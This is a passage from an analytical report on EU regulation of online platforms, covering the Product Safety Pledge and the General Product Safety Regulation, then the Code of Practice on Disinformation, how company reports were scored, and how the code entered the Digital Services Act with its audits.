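The revised pledge of March 2023 addressed some of these weaknesses. Under the European Commission's *Product Safety Pledge +* (2023), marketplaces would try to find identical listings within three working days, email people who had bought a recalled product, and let authorities' software search their sites. Emailing buyers is probably the most valuable addition, because a marketplace knows who they are. One EU country told the OECD that people rarely returned more than 10 per cent of a recalled product unless they had bought it online.

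The new indicators included totals as well as percentages, and the number of customers told about recalls. Marketplaces still did not have to report how many removed products were listed again, or check a sample of listings to estimate how many were unsafe.

Two days after the signing, the European Parliament approved the General Product Safety Regulation by 569 votes to 13. According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the regulation applies from 13 December 2024. The main clauses compare as follows.

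| Subject | 2018 pledge | Pledge+ | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with authorities | A single contact point | Same | A contact point registered with Safety Gate, and another for consumers |
| Demands from authorities | React to notices within two working days | Same | Obey removal orders within two working days |
| Reports from customers | Respond within five working days | Same | Process within three working days |
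| Identical listings | No specific promise | Try to find them within three working days | Remove them if the authority's order covers them |
| Tracing suppliers | Answer authorities' data requests | Same | Same, in nearly the same words |
| Repeat offenders | Unspecified measures | Same | Suspend sellers who frequently offer non-compliant products, after a warning |
| Recalls | Help to inform consumers | Contact buyers directly | Contact buyers directly |
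| Authorities' search software | No promise | Allow access | Allow access |
| Reappearing listings | Take preventive measures | Same | No separate duty |
| Training sellers | Provide information or training | Same | No training duty, but listings must have space for manufacturer and safety details |
| Regular figures | Two pooled indicators | Four fuller ones | No equivalent; the DSA requires separate reports on content moderation |

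Parts of the Regulation seem to be based on the pledge, whose 2018 text already included the two-day deadline and the clause on tracing suppliers. The duties on recalls and search software in Pledge+ more likely came from the Regulation, since negotiators had agreed on it in November 2022, four months before companies signed the revised pledge. Signatories began to apply Pledge+ in December 2023, so for these duties they mainly promised to comply with the Regulation a year before it applied.

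The Regulation applies to every marketplace that serves EU consumers, and national authorities can penalise those that break it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346* explains that the marketplace duties also cover products with their own safety laws. Toys and electrical goods are among these products. The Regulation requires a responsible company inside the EU for each product and lets consumers bring collective actions. The deadlines are in this law because the DSA covers all illegal content and, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) notes, has no provisions specific to dangerous products.

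The Commission's draft said that the pledge had proved its worth but that its voluntary nature and limited membership made it less effective. Parltrack also records an amendment in the Parliament that would have said instead that the pledge had "proven insufficient to effectively protect consumers". The Commission's version fits the evidence better, because the pledge's clearest defect was that most marketplaces had not signed it.

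The law stops short of what consumer groups wanted. BEUC complained in its position paper *A New General Product Safety Regulation* (2022) that the drafts left loopholes for third-party sellers on marketplaces. Under the final text, a marketplace that only hosts a seller still does not take on the manufacturer's or importer's responsibility for the product.

### Enforcement since 2024

National authorities made their first coordinated check under the Regulation in 2025, on baby products. According to Spielwarenmesse's *EU safety sweep half of online baby care products fail safety requirements*, 52 per cent met the requirements, or 65 per cent on very large online platforms. Much of the non-compliance was missing information, with 48 per cent of listings lacking essential details about the manufacturer, so this is not a laboratory failure rate like BEUC's. More worryingly, 16 of the products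 were already in Safety Gate as dangerous.

Authorities sent 252 orders and other requests, and marketplaces replied to 79 per cent of them. Only 53 per cent of the marketplaces had registered with Safety Gate, although registration is required and takes little effort. Some products reappeared after they were removed. A promise or an order addressed to one marketplace can't keep a product off other platforms, and Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes results of its first product surveillance test* reports that many of the removed products turned up there with no warning.

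By the end of 2025, more than 1,200 marketplaces had registered, according to Eunews. The Brussels Times reported in *Dangerous product alerts rise 13% as EU strengthens safety rules* that authorities issued a record 4,671 alerts that year, 13 per cent more than in 2024. The rise could mean more dangerous products or better detection.

The Commission has also used the DSA against the largest marketplaces. In June 2025 it preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to limit the risk of illegal products, partly because it did not properly apply its own penalties to sellers who repeatedly broke the rules. AliExpress had promised in 2018, as a founding signatory of the pledge, to act against such sellers, but the public could not tell from the ten pooled reports whether it was keeping that promise.

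A month later the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Temu, which had not signed the pledge. The Commission's test purchases indicated that Temu shoppers were very likely to encounter non-compliant products, such as baby toys and small electronics. The Commission also objected that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry rather than on its own marketplace. With this objection, the Commission came close to demanding an estimate of how much of what a marketplace offers is illegal, which signatories never had to provide under the pledge.

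The pledge continues as half of a broader Consumer Protection Pledge and is still open to new companies. The first report on Pledge+ was due to cover December 2023 to May 2024, according to the European Commission's *Safety of products sold online*. But in August 2026 the Commission's *Progress reports on the implementation of the Product Safety Pledge* (2023) still listed nothing after the tenth report on the original pledge, and in September the only report on its *Consumer Protection Pledge* page was about digital consumer rights. Other countries have copied the model, including Australia, where Temu joined the local pledge in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Product safety pledge to ensure product safety in e-commerce*.

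The debate in Europe has shifted to who should enforce the law. BEUC (2026) favours an EU market surveillance authority with central powers for cases that affect several countries. A single body could then act against a marketplace, instead of each national authority sending its own orders.

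## Company reports scored by outsiders: the EU disinformation code

No test of how well a platform limits disinformation is comparable to the laboratory tests that consumer groups could order on toys bought from a marketplace. From 2018 to 2024, most of the evidence on the EU disinformation code came from the companies' own reports. Regulators and academics looked for gaps in these reports and checked the companies' claims against what outsiders could see. The platforms also paid for a first attempt to measure how easily people could find disinformation on their services.

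### The 2018 code

In May 2018 the European Commission convened a two-group forum to draft the code. Platforms and advertising bodies wrote the text, and a "Sounding Board" of media, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics commented on it. According to the Commission, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and the advertising industry signed in October 2018, Microsoft in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020.

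The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that someone spreads for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Its 15 commitments cover advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts, tools for users, and research. Companies do not commit to deleting falsehoods, and under the code they should not remove lawful content solely because they think it is false.

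Most of the commitments describe efforts rather than results. Companies would "invest in" features that help people find diverse views, "encourage" research, and use "reasonable efforts" towards disclosing advertisements about political issues. The code also lists "Key Performance Indicators", which would normally be numbers for judging progress, but the first is a promise to write an annual report, which "may include" details of what the company has done. Signatories also promised to choose an outside organisation to review these reports. A company could leave the code, or any single commitment, at any time. If it broke its promises, the other signatories could only invite it to withdraw.

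The Sounding Board (2018) objected that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement, and called it "by no means self-regulation". The European Federation of Journalists (EFJ 2018) publicly rejected the code for the same reasons on the day it appeared. The companies signed it three weeks later.

### Checks during the 2019 elections

The Commission published the first company reports in January 2019 (EUbusiness, *Code of Practice against disinformation*, 2019). Facebook, Google and Twitter then reported every month until the European Parliament elections in May. ERGA, a group of national media regulators, helped the Commission, concentrating on political advertising.

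All three companies set up public libraries of political advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), Facebook ran about 444,000 such advertisements in the EU between March and September 2019, for which advertisers paid some €31.5 million. The libraries were a gain because Europeans had not been able to look up this information before. The Commission also found more progress in the areas it had monitored before the elections than on tools for users and access for researchers. Close monitoring may have caused this difference, but companies may also have found it easier to build a library than to share their data.

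Regulators could not tell whether the libraries were complete. ERGA (2020) asked twice for an extract of each company's database showing every advertisement, political or not, from a given period. The companies never supplied one. National regulators therefore looked for advertisements themselves during later elections and compared them with the libraries:

- In Hungary, the regulator examined 816 Facebook advertisements and found that some obviously political ones had no label and did not appear in the library.
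- In Poland, party advertisements that ran on YouTube were missing from Google's library. Twitter's library stopped working for the two weeks before polling day and came back immediately afterwards.
- In the United Kingdom, Ofcom found that Google identified an advertiser only by the web address in the advertisement, so one party's advertisement could appear to come from its opponent.

These checks were small. The Polish team looked at about 80 advertisements over five days, and nobody could calculate what share of all political advertising was missing from the libraries. But the checks showed that the libraries had gaps, which the companies' monthly totals could not have shown.

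### The 2020 assessments

ERGA's report also covered the code's whole first year. Thirteen national regulators had planned to check the companies' annual reports against what they could find in their own countries, but the reports, published in October 2019, contained so few national figures that the regulators had little to check. ERGA and the Commission sent the platforms specific questions about each country and received generic answers. The signatories also had no outside reviewer, though they had promised one. ERGA calls this a breach of the code, while the main text of the Commission's assessment says that signatories were "unable to engage" a suitable organisation.

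ERGA also found that companies had interpreted the same commitments very differently. Facebook paid fact-checkers in some countries and cut the visibility of posts the fact-checkers rated false by up to 80 per cent. Google offered fact-checkers tools and training but did not demote content they had debunked, and Twitter did not work with them regularly. Facebook did not let fact-checkers assess politicians' statements, and the Dutch news site NU.nl left its programme in November 2019 for that reason.

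Researchers' access to data followed a similar pattern. Facebook had announced a partnership called Social Science One to share data with academics. In December 2019 the partnership's European advisers complained publicly about delays and the poor scientific value of the data they had received. Two months later Facebook released data on 38 million web links. ERGA had finished its monitoring by then and said it would check later how useful the data were.

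The Commission's assessment, published in September 2020, was more favourable. The Commission credited the code with making platforms' policies more transparent and prompting platforms to change some of them. It grouped the shortcomings under four headings: uneven application across companies and countries, vague definitions, gaps in coverage, and the limits of self-regulation. Companies had promised little about bought "likes" and followers, for instance, and nothing about how narrowly a political advertiser could target voters.

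Many of the achievements the Commission listed were counts of company actions. Google had acted 314,288 times against EU advertising accounts for misrepresentation, and Twitter had rejected 11,307 advertisements under its policy on unacceptable business practices. But the code's definition of disinformation excludes misleading advertising, so many of these cases probably had nothing to do with disinformation. The Commission acknowledged that some of the policies were not designed for that purpose, but still stated that enforcement had "effectively contributed" to making disinformation less profitable. Four pages later, it wrote that it was unclear whether the measures had affected sites that persistently spread disinformation without hiding their identity. The later, more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

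The companies said they needed loose indicators because their business models differed. Their reason has some merit, since a search engine and a social network cannot report all the same things, but it doesn't explain why so few figures were available by country.

For the future, the Commission wanted service-level indicators that would record the results of each company's policies, and structural indicators that would show how common disinformation was overall. Valdani, Vicari and Associates, a consultancy working for the Commission, suggested recruiting a representative panel in each country whose members would agree to have their news reading tracked. Researchers could then see how much of it came from known sources of disinformation. This would have measured outcomes and depended much less on what platforms chose to disclose.

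### The strengthened code of 2022

ERGA recommended replacing self-regulation with co-regulation. The Commission published guidance in 2021, and 34 signatories presented a much longer code in June 2022. The table compares the 2018 text with *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022).

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 15 | 44, divided into 128 measures |
| Choice of commitments | Companies sign those that suit their services | Same, but they must explain why they leave any out |
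| Reports | Yearly, in no common format | Every six months for very large platforms, on a common template |
| Figures by country | No requirement | Required for many measures |
| Outside review | One organisation to review all reports, never appointed | Independent audits, which very large platforms pay for |
| Coordination | Meetings of signatories | A permanent task force |
| Information for the public | Separate company reports | A searchable website, the Transparency Centre |
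| Overall effect | No measure | Structural indicators within nine months |

Each measure now stated what a company had to report, so a reader could at least see when an answer was missing. Under the commitment on data for researchers, for example, companies had to say how much they had paid towards an independent body to vet research proposals, and how many projects had received data.

The companies kept considerable control. They decided which commitments were relevant to their services. The European Commission chairs the task force, which includes the signatories, ERGA and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. The task force decides by consensus, so a single platform can block a change to the reporting rules. The Commission said that the code as a whole met its expectations but that it did not endorse the code. It left signatories responsible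 for making their commitments effective.

### Scoring 859 pages

The first reports under the new code, from early 2023, ran to 859 pages. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) scored the reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter with the help of academic colleagues. FuJo, a research institute in Dublin, announced the first results in September 2023 in *Major Platforms Disinformation Fight Under Scrutiny in new CoP Monitor Report*.

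For each measure a company had signed, the researchers recorded whether the written answer was complete and whether the company had supplied all the figures and used a suitable method to calculate them. They gave the response an overall score of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). A company received a 2 if it had made an effort but left notable gaps, and no score if it reasonably claimed that a measure did not apply to its service. Two people coded each section independently, and Mündges and Park settled the disagreements.

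| Company | Measures with incomplete written answers | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |
| All except Twitter | 49% | 58% | 2.0 |

Under the strict scoring standard, an answer counted as incomplete if it omitted one relevant aspect, and figures could count as missing because they lacked a national breakdown. Google's score therefore does not mean that it left half of its report blank. The differences between the first four companies are also too small to support a ranking on a partly subjective scale. Twitter's report, however, did have many empty sections, and much of the rest seemed to come straight from its website. Twitter left the code that May.

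The scores cover six sections of the code.

| Section | Incomplete written answers | Missing or unsuitable figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising | 56% | 0% | 2.2 |
| Advertising revenue | 58% | 64% | 1.9 |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 56% | 94% | 1.9 |
| Tools for users | 37% | 52% | 1.9 |
| Fact-checkers | 63% | 72% | 1.7 |
| Researchers | 83% | 89% | 1.6 |

The scores for political advertising look better than they should, because three of the five companies opted out of most of that section, saying they banned such advertisements. Mündges and Park did not test the bans, but they cite earlier research that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient. They gave no scores for the three sections on running and monitoring the code. Many measures in those sections had no reporting requirements of their own, and companies often answered that they were taking part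 in the task force, which outsiders cannot check without its minutes.

Some answers were long but did not address the question. When asked about tools that improve critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign to teach young people about privacy settings and screen time. When asked what data on YouTube researchers could use, Google named Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not which videos YouTube recommends or removes. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its labels for fact-checked posts but gave little evidence.

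A complete report can still be inaccurate, and the study did not systematically assess accuracy. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067 per cent of its monthly users, or about one in 15,000, while Meta estimated around 5 per cent for its own platforms. The companies may have counted different things, but a gap this large needs an explanation. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, gave figures for only four of twelve manipulative techniques and said it could not compute the others. For fake followers, it counted the fake accounts that followed someone, so an account that followed 500 people counted once.

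The code included a warning that the first reports might need improvement, and the study did not cover the second round, from September 2023. The study's scores are a fair description of how companies began under the 2022 code, but they don't show whether the reporting improved.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents fact-checking organisations, published feedback on the first reports in 2023. Fact-checkers are well placed to judge this part of the code because they know which platforms have contracts with them. They also have an interest in how it is judged, since the code commits platforms to financially sustainable cooperation with them. Mündges and Park, who had no contracts with platforms to protect, also found serious gaps in the reporting on fact-checking. Google did not give the number of its agreements with fact-checkers in each country, and it did not separate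 its funding for fact-checking in the EU from its funding worldwide. LinkedIn mentioned pilot arrangements with two news agencies without describing them or saying whether they focused on Europe.

### Measuring how common disinformation is

The signatories had promised to publish structural indicators by March 2023. In September 2022, EDMO proposed six areas to measure, including the audience for disinformation and the money it earns. But EDMO (2023) records that by December the working group had not agreed, because the data the platforms offered could not be compared across platforms. The platforms replied that they had done all they could within the deadlines and their legal constraints.

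Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn then commissioned a pilot study from TrustLab, a company that monitors harmful content for platforms and governments. The study covered two of the six areas in three countries. EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of Structural Indicators published* attributes this narrow scope to the short timetable and the limited resources negotiated with the platforms, which paid for the work.

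TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023) describes the method. Researchers typed keywords associated with popular false claims into each platform's own search box in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They collected 6,155 posts from 4,460 accounts and judged which posts were false or misleading. TrustLab called the resulting share "discoverability":

discoverability = false or misleading posts ÷ all posts sampled from the searches

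TrustLab found that false or misleading posts made up 42.8 per cent of its sample on Twitter, 31.3 per cent on Facebook and 8.2 per cent on YouTube. On Twitter, these posts drew almost twice as much engagement, on average, as the other posts in the sample. TrustLab classed 8 to 9 per cent of the sampled accounts on Twitter and Facebook as spreading disinformation, compared with 0.8 per cent on YouTube.

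The searches targeted subjects on which false claims were common, in countries that TrustLab considered more likely than others to be targets, so these figures do not mean that 43 per cent of all posts on Twitter were false. Mündges and Park object that people mostly see posts in personalised feeds rather than by searching for them. This is the most serious problem with the measure, because a platform could improve its score by cleaning up its search results while its feed kept recommending the same posts.

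The companies that paid for the study had an interest in good results, but two facts make this less worrying. Facebook, whose owner was one of the funders, had the second-worst score, and TrustLab kept Twitter in the study after it had left the code. Despite its faults, the pilot gave readers figures they could compare across platforms, which they could not do with the companies' own data.

A second study added France, according to the Transparency Centre's *Structural Indicators*. TrustLab (2024) tripled the sample and reported that platforms had taken no action on 95 per cent of the posts it found to contain misinformation. This figure overstates their inaction, because a search can't find posts the platforms have deleted and a researcher usually can't see whether a platform has made a post less visible. It does show that labels were rare on the false posts that remained, which is relevant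 to Meta's confidence in its labels, although the figure combines several platforms.

The European Commission presented the pilot as a first set of structural indicators. Mündges and Park considered the promise of such indicators still unfulfilled in 2024. The text of the code supports them, because it required indicators for the whole EU and for each member state, and the pilot covered only three of the 27. Mündges and Park were almost as critical of EDMO's alternative, which they found vague in places, although Park worked for EDMO.

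### What unverified reports can reveal

Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has a policy, but they usually need its internal data to see how often it applies the policy. ERGA's regulators could not draw their own sample of advertisements from the companies' databases, and academics who used Facebook's data could not check it for bias. Companies cite privacy law and the risk of leaks as reasons for limiting access, a reasonable concern after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users. But ERGA noted that the same companies delivered large quantities of personal data to advertisers.

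The reports were still worth requiring. Several months before Twitter left the code, the blank sections in its report were a sign that it had lost interest. Because the platforms used a common template, readers could compare TikTok's figure for fake accounts with Meta's and see that it looked odd. Outsiders can also test specific claims, as the regulators did when they searched the libraries for advertisements they had already seen. Mündges and Park point to similar work by a NATO research centre, whose reports show that platforms struggle to stop businesses that sell fake engagement.

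### A code without a definition of success

EU DisinfoLab argues that the code never defined success or failure, so nobody can tell whether it is achieving its aims. The Sounding Board had made much the same complaint before the first companies signed. The 2022 code required companies to report much more information but did not define what result would be good enough. If discoverability on Facebook fell from 31 to 25 per cent, the company could call this progress and its critics could call it failure, and the code would provide no standard for settling the disagreement.

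Free-speech advocates disliked the vagueness for a different reason. ARTICLE 19's *EU*, a statement on the 2018 code, objected that the Commission was keeping companies under pressure by monitoring them "on an undefined basis". A company that doesn't know what will satisfy officials may remove lawful speech to avoid a stricter law. An undefined standard can therefore influence what people may say even if the code is too weak to hold companies to anything.

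The signatories could have set targets for most of the code without ruling on the truth of any post. For example, they could have agreed what share of political advertisements must appear in a library, or how quickly a company must answer a researcher's request for data. There is a good argument against a target for the amount of false content, because somebody would have to decide what is false, and platforms could reach the target by deleting anything doubtful. The 2022 code does set one fairly clear standard, that platforms should use fact-checkers' work in every EU country and language. According to the Transparency Centre's *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the commitments did not change when the text became a DSA code of conduct in 2025, so auditors now have to judge compliance with a code that mostly lacks clear standards.

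## How the disinformation code entered EU law, and who left it

The disinformation code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act in 2025. By then, the platforms were committed to much less of it than in 2022. Twitter had left in 2023. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok stayed but dropped nearly a third of their commitments shortly before auditors could begin to check them.

### Recognition, benchmark and audit

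Article 45 of the DSA governs recognition. The signatories applied for it in October 2024, and on 13 February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators separately concluded that the code met the law's conditions. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, adds that both called on the signatories to implement the structural indicators, which were still unfinished almost two years after the deadline. The code therefore gained recognition without a working measure of its overall effect. Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, this date let auditors check compliance with the code alongside platforms' other duties under the DSA.

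Recognition matters mainly because of Article 35, which requires very large platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks of their services. The article lists cooperation through codes of conduct as one possible measure, so a platform can cite the code in its defence. The Commission's summary of the decision, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), reserves this benefit for "full adherence". In practice that means adhering to the commitments relevant to a service, which the company initially identifies.

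Article 37 of the DSA governs the yearly audit, which covers a platform's compliance with the DSA and with any code commitments it has made. The platform has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. Companies also have some influence over the standard they are audited against, because under the current text, published as *The Code* on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. These benchmarks may differ between companies.

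Breaking the code is still not an offence. If an auditor finds that a platform has not kept a promise to label false posts, the platform has to answer the auditor. If signatories systematically fail to keep their commitments, the Commission and the board may "invite" them to take action. To fine a platform, the Commission would have to show that the platform had broken the DSA itself, for instance because its measures against disinformation were inadequate as a whole. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) sets out the usual stages of enforcement: requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A company can also settle by agreeing to binding commitments.

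Joining the code remains voluntary, although Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, in *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), call it only "allegedly" voluntary. A signatory can still drop any commitments that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable" if it explains why and discusses the change with the code's task force. It can also leave the code entirely by notifying the task force. A very large platform outside the code is still subject to Article 35, so it needs some other way to deal with disinformation.

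### Twitter's exit and the fine on X

Twitter therefore broke no rule by leaving in May 2023. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president responsible for the code, acknowledged that it was voluntary but warned that officials would now scrutinise the company's compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". Interface noted in late 2025 that Twitter was still the only platform that had left the 2022 code completely.

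The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began to apply that August, and in December 2023 the Commission opened a formal investigation of the company, by then called X. The investigation covered transparency and the management of systemic risks, including X's reliance on users to moderate content. X's Community Notes system lets users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and publishes a note if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that platforms could choose any model as long as it was effective (Blenkinsop, *We do not censor social media, EU says in response to Meta*, 2025). The investigation was examining whether Community Notes was effective (The Brussels Times, *EU 'categorically rejects' Mark Zuckerberg's accusations of censorship*, 2025).

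On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The fine was for transparency failures, including inadequate advertising disclosure and a verification badge that misled users, not for leaving the code or for the amount of disinformation on X. The DSA requires every very large platform to keep a public repository of its advertisements, whether or not it has signed the code. Albert (2025) noted in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the investigation of X's risk management was still open after two years.

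By leaving the code, X may have drawn the Commission's attention sooner, as Jourová implied it would. But the investigation also followed concern about illegal content on X after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, so leaving the code can't be the only reason for it.

### Fewer promises before the first audit

Companies that wanted to change their commitments before the conversion had to submit new lists with their applications. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a campaign group that signed the code in 2023, compared these lists with those from 2022. The figures below come from DRI's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, which divides the code into 132 measures.

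| Service | Measures signed, 2022 | Measures signed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
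| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| All eleven | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The total understates the retreat because the companies kept most of their promises about running the code, such as attending meetings and maintaining its website.

| Subject | Average per service, 2022 | Average per service, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
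| Researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising revenue | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |

Excluding the last row, the average number of measures per service fell 44 per cent, from 44.5 to 24.8. More than half of the remaining promises were about administering the code itself.

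These numbers weight every measure equally and count companies' promises rather than their conduct. A company may keep doing something it no longer promises to do. LinkedIn, for example, withdrew from all the fact-checking measures, but its 2024 risk assessment had listed work with external fact-checkers among its defences.

LinkedIn's stated reason was that the measures were out of proportion to its level of risk. This is hard to accept, because the same risk assessment had rated election misinformation and related problems as likely, critical in severity and "high" risk overall. Google dropped fact-checking from Search and YouTube, saying the measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", which is almost exactly the code's wording for permissible withdrawals. It said it had other tools to help people judge what they read, but did not identify them in its list of commitments.

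LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped its commitments on media literacy and safe design, and complained that such terms were too vague. DRI replies that the code is more specific than the DSA and therefore easier to audit. For media literacy, the code calls for figures on how many people saw a campaign and how they interacted with it. DRI is right that an auditor could check those figures. But they would not show whether the campaign had improved anyone's "critical thinking", and a cautious lawyer might well advise against promising that.

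Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking commitments for Facebook and Instagram, even though Mark Zuckerberg had announced on 7 January 2025 that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta said it would keep reviewing whether the commitments still applied. TikTok dropped its commitment to integrate fact-checkers' work into its service but kept others, including financially sustainable cooperation with fact-checkers, on condition that signatories with similar services did the same. Such a condition can keep signatories committed as long as none wants to leave first, but it also allows TikTok to withdraw if Meta does, without breaking its commitments.

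The timing of the cuts has two plausible explanations. Conversion exposed each promise to an audit, which gave companies a reason to remove any they might fail to keep. Interface suggests instead that some platforms withdrew to please the new Trump administration, since the Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office. The audit explanation fits the pattern of cuts somewhat better, because Microsoft cut most of the four companies and Meta cut least, even though Meta had just made the most public political gesture.

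The damage also varies by subject. All the platforms dropped the promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted their data, although EDMO had already begun work on one. The DSA has since filled part of this gap. Under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025, qualified researchers can apply for platforms' internal data, and national regulators handle the applications. Fact-checkers have no comparable legal right to contracts with platforms, though many depend on platforms for much of their income.

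### From political advertising promises to a ban

Political advertising was the part of the code that most clearly became law. A separate EU regulation, adopted in March 2024 and in force for most purposes since October 2025, legally requires the labels and disclosure that signatories had promised since 2018. Each advertisement must show who paid for it and which election or law it concerns. The regulation also restricts targeting, which the 2018 code had left out. Where the code and the regulation overlap, the regulation takes precedence.

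Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied, because the regulation's definitions were too broad for it to identify such advertisements reliably at scale. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable, and stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue advertisements that October. TikTok and Microsoft had already banned them.

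Google and Meta had run their voluntary ad libraries for six years. Under the code, each company could largely decide for itself what counted as political, and a missing label had no direct legal consequence. The regulation took away that discretion and added penalties. Political advertising was also a small enough business to give up, judging by what advertisers had paid Facebook around the 2019 European elections.

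The bans make it harder for campaigns to buy targeted messages, which some voters will welcome, but smaller parties and charities lose a cheap way to reach people. To enforce its ban, Google still has to tell political advertisements from others, so the difficulty it cited remains. DRI found that political actors got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania.

Google, Microsoft and TikTok nonetheless used their bans as a reason to drop all the code's measures on political advertising, including those meant to produce a common definition. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on enforcement. DRI wants all the companies to report how many political advertisements they remove and how long removal takes, since otherwise outsiders must search the general advertising repositories for those the companies missed.

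### The first reports and audits

In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the code was recognised, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) called the code "a significant and meaningful benchmark" for companies that comply with it. The figures in Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) still mostly measure activity, such as the removal of more than 6 million advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for breaking Meta's misinformation policy. Meta also labelled over 810,000 advertisements with the name of whoever paid for them, presumably mostly before its ban in October. The report repeats that Meta is still evaluating whether to continue its practices under the code, and mentions Community Notes as a possible reason for changes. Meta has not introduced the notes in the EU, but it was testing them in 16 Latin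 American countries by September 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

The hate speech code went through its first audits in 2025, a year earlier than the disinformation code, but the audits were incomplete. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, records that five of the seven very large platforms that had signed the code included results in their audit reports. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments.

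The DSA's other audits give reason for caution. Albert reviewed the first 19 reports, from 2024, and found that auditors had mostly checked whether platforms had documented their procedures for managing risk, and had seldom judged whether those procedures worked. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold their opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, partly because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Auditors gave no opinion on four platforms' risk management for this reason.

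FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow that advice. It concluded that X had failed to assess basic risks, including those from its recommendation system, and was the only auditor to give a platform a negative opinion on this subject. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO. Changing auditors is legal and can protect their independence, but BDO, which belongs to the industry group, gave no opinion on the matters under investigation.

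Compact reports that the share of negative audit opinions across all obligations fell from 11 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025, while the share of positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. It regards this as an improvement in compliance, though KPMG has an interest here because it audits some of the platforms. The published shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they appear to leave out cases where the auditor gave no opinion. If they do, X's change of auditor would itself have lowered the negative share.

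Auditors were due to cover the disinformation code for the first time in the 2025–26 cycle. Platforms were still publishing that cycle's reports when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December. No overview of the auditors' findings on the code seems to have appeared yet. Readers of any future overview will need to compare it with the companies' lists of commitments. Interface points out that an auditor checks only the commitments still on a platform's list, so LinkedIn could pass after dropping more than half of its own, and could then use the result to defend its record.

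### Is the code going nowhere?

In July 2026 EU DisinfoLab wrote that the code "risks going nowhere" and might already be on that path. It objected that success was undefined and that nobody could hold a platform to account for applying its policies inconsistently or reporting selectively. It also noted that the code had not come up at the latest meeting of the board of national regulators. One meeting is weak evidence of neglect, but the accountability objection is stronger, because the audits had so far led to no public consequence for a broken promise.

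The Commission has continued to use the code. In November 2026 it opened a consultation on new election guidelines under Article 35. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* cites practices developed under the code, notably a rapid response system for elections and crises. The code may therefore have more influence as a source of ideas for guidelines than as a set of promises.

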